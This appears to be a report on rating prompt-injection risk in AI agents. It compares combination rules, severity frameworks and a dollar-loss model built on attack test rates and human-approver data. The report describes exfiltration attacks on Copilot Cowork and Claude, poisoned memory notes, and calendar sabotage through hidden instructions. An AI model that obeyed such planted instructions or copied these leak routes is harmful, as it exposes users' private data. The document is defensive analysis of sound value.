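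When more than one combination is dangerous, there may be no weights that separate the dangerous combinations from the harmless ones. Suppose an agent can pay from bank 1 if it has both the login and the approval code for bank 1, and likewise for bank 2. A login for one bank and a code for the other are useless together. The two matched pairs contain the same four items as the two mismatched pairs, so their points add up to the same total. At least one mismatched pair must therefore score at least as high as the lower-scoring matched pair, and any cut-off that flags both matched pairs will also flag a harmless one.

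### What combination rules miss

The rule depends on correctly identifying what an agent can do, which is hard. Willison, in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, describes an attack on Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent that could send messages to its own user's inbox without approval. This ability could leak data, although it looks harmless. A message could contain an image that loaded from an attacker's website, and opening the message sent data out through the image's address.

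In another case, Anthropic's Claude could visit only web addresses that came from the user, from a search or from a page it had already fetched. A researcher built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and persuaded Claude to spell out the user's name by following the links. Anthropic has fixed this flaw. An assessor could easily have recorded property C as absent in both cases.

Two properties can also be enough to cause harm. In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison objects that an agent without access to private data can still do damage if it takes untrustworthy input and can change things. A hostile message could make an assistant fill a shared calendar with false appointments. Willison concedes that an exception would spoil the rule's simplicity.

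The rule covers only a single session, so long-term memory weakens it. A poisoned note saved in one session can reach a later session that reads no outside mail. An assessor should count such notes as untrustworthy input.

Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover agents' own mistakes, excessive permissions or false information in replies, and that a user may confirm a warning without reading it. The rule also doesn't account for how much data an agent can access, so an agent that can read ten old invoices and one that can read every customer's file both have property B.

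The rule may instead be too strict now that models have improved. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports tests in which an outside company, Trajectory Labs, tried each of 72 hidden-instruction attacks ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, where software checks each action and blocks risky ones.

This is a strong result, but it doesn't show that the success rate is zero. If all 720 attempts were independent, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.4%. But the attempts were ten tries each of 72 attacks, and if only the attacks are independent, the rate could be as high as about 4%. Trajectory Labs also tuned the attacks against an older model, whereas a real attacker could practise on the current one. Willison argues that even a 1% failure rate is too high because attackers will look for the attack that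 gets through.

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode takes the stricter approach of limiting ChatGPT's outgoing network requests with fixed rules. Willison prefers this kind of protection because an attacker's wording can't change what a fixed rule blocks. Hidden instructions can still distort ChatGPT's answers, but they are much less likely to send out the user's data.

### An estimate in dollars

A company could instead estimate how much money it is likely to lose. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) multiplies how often a harmful sequence of events starts, how likely it is to run to completion, and how much harm follows. FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk), a method companies use for ordinary security risks, also combines the frequency of losses with their size.

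For hidden instructions, let $N$ be the number of attempted attacks in a year and $p$ the chance that one succeeds if nobody reviews the assistant's actions. Let $c$ be the share of harmful actions that an approver stops, and $L$ the loss from each success. The expected loss in a year is

$$E = N \times p \times (1 - c) \times L.$$

These are the inputs:

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
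| Attempts a year | 1 | 10 | 100 | Assumed |
| Success rate without a reviewer | 0.09% | 1.3% | 19% | Tests of coding agents |
| Share an approver stops | 5% | 13.6% | 17% | Experiment with coding agents |
| Loss per success | $10,000 | $100,000 | $1 million | Assumed |

The success rates come from the Trajectory Labs tests, this time without extra safeguards. On average, attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's latest models and 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. For every input except approval, the middle value is the geometric mean of the low and high values.

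The approval figures come from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Without an approver, the middle values give an expected loss of 10 × 1.3% × $100,000 = $13,000 a year. An approver reduces this by 13.6%, to about $11,200.

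Multiplying all the low values or all the high ones would give a range from $9 to $19 million, but the extremes are unlikely to coincide. Murray and colleagues therefore use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value from each range and multiplies them. For this example, a formula gives the same answer if the inputs are independent, each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, and the values follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale:

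| Result | Nobody reviews individual actions | A person approves every action |
|---|---|---|
| Middle estimate of the annual loss | $13,000 | $11,200 |
| 90% range | $190 to $880,000 | $170 to $760,000 |
| Chance of at least one success a year, at the middle values | 12% | 11% |

### The input that matters most

Changing one input at a time shows which one affects the result most. Without an approver, varying either the number of attempts or the loss per success gives an annual loss between $1,300 and $130,000. Varying the success rate gives between $900 and $190,000, so the choice of model matters slightly more than anything else in this example. That ranking depends on the assumed ranges. For a company that could lose anything from $1,000 to $10 million, the size of the loss would matter most.

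The comparison between the two autonomy levels is much more stable. Approval reduces the expected loss by 13.6% whether there are two attempts a year or two thousand, because the other inputs are the same in both columns. Across the estimated range for how often the approver stops a harmful action, approval reduces the loss only to between $10,800 and $12,400. To estimate the effect of removing the approver, the company mainly needs to know how often that person stops a harmful action.

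Software may catch dangerous commands better than a human approver does. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, which would reduce the middle estimate to about $1,400. Adding a person would have caught only six more of the 1,053 commands. Yet OWASP's autonomy factor would rate an assistant checked only by software as fully autonomous, and an assistant with a mostly inattentive human approver as having no autonomy.

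The figures come with caveats. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and a command that deletes files may be easier or harder to spot than a suspicious attachment. Anthropic also sells the software that did so well. An approver at a small company who reads five replies a day might catch far more than 13.6%.

The company can also use the estimate to decide whether approval is worth paying for. Suppose checking a reply takes ten seconds. For 50,000 replies a year, that is about 139 hours, or $5,600 at $40 an hour. If the approver prevents 13.6% of the loss, approval saves money only if the expected loss without it is above about $41,000. Under the ranges above, the chance of that is roughly one in three.

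The company still has reason to keep approval, because it is worth its cost on average, though it probably isn't in any particular case. The average over the whole range is more than $300,000 because a few very bad combinations of inputs outweigh all the mild ones.

Testing the company's own assistant could change the decision. If tests showed that attacks succeed only 0.1% of the time, the average would fall to about $7,000, and approval would no longer be worth its cost against this threat. Approval might still be worthwhile for catching ordinary mistakes.

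### Objections to the numbers

The most obvious objection is the lack of data. Two of the four inputs above are assumptions, and Murray, Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that there is little data linking AI systems to actual harm. But a likelihood rating of 3 relies on the same missing data and, unlike a range from $190 to $880,000, doesn't show how uncertain it is.

Murray and colleagues also argue that numbers are easier to prove wrong than verbal descriptions. If a model predicts ten times as much damage and the damage doesn't rise, someone can look for the faulty estimate, whereas "a significant increase" could mean almost anything. This argument is good for forecasts about a whole industry but weaker for one company. At the middle values, the email assistant would have a 27% chance of going ten years without a successful attack, so a decade without one would be only weak evidence against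 the estimate.

Estimates can look more precise than they are when people repeat the middle value and drop the range. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of how AI could help cyber attackers, and they advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet. Rounding estimates and printing the range next to each one both help.

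The same project shows how much expert time the method can take. Nine security experts each made two rounds of estimates, with a discussion in between, for only one of the project's nine models. The researchers used language models as substitute experts to scale up the method. The language models' probability estimates were close to the experts', but their estimates of how much AI would increase quantities such as the number of attackers were often lower. Their estimates also showed less uncertainty, particularly about very capable AI. Estimates from language models could therefore understate both the risk and the uncertainty.

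Probability estimates still rely on expert judgement, but now to choose the scenario, the ranges and the shape of the curve. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about probabilities, and those quantities are the inputs a company is least likely to have records for.

Estimating each input separately helps people find where they disagree. Two managers who score hidden instructions 5 and 7 may argue for an hour without finding out why their scores differ. But if they estimate attacks per year, and one expects ten while the other expects a thousand, they can check the mail filter's logs. Some inputs can't be checked this way, such as how much a future leak would cost.

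### Which decision each method suits

For hidden instructions, the methods give quite different answers about the approver:

| Method | A person approves every action | Nobody reviews individual actions |
|---|---|---|
| Draft SSVC table, agent level from the extra tables | Out-of-Cycle | Out-of-Cycle |
| Draft SSVC table, agent level chosen directly | Scheduled | Out-of-Cycle |
| Rule of Two | Allowed | Not allowed |
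| Middle estimate of the annual loss | $11,200 | $13,000 |

Part of the disagreement arises because the methods serve different purposes. SSVC is best for deciding how soon to fix a known flaw. A team can check whether attackers are using the flaw and change its response if their activity changes, which is harder with a general severity rating. OWASP wants SSVC's decision tree to turn an AIVSS severity band into an action, but the current draft has no place to enter a band. The CVE Program recommends having a language model attempt the SSVC analysis where practical, to cope with the rising number of flaws.

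The Rule of Two is most useful before an agent exists, when developers are choosing its tools and permissions. It takes minutes to apply and requires no attack data. It is less useful for deciding whether an existing approver is good enough, because it treats approval as a solution and doesn't account for how often approval works.

Probability estimates suit decisions about money and limits. Murray, Barrett and colleagues give an example from aviation, where US rules require failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. A company could similarly refuse to run an assistant that has more than a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. This limit is easier to enforce than a ban on "High" risks, provided someone can estimate the probability well enough. Estimating probabilities for all 45 cells of a table with fifteen threats and three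 autonomy levels would rarely be worth the effort, but a few hours of estimation costs little compared with paying someone to approve 50,000 replies every year.
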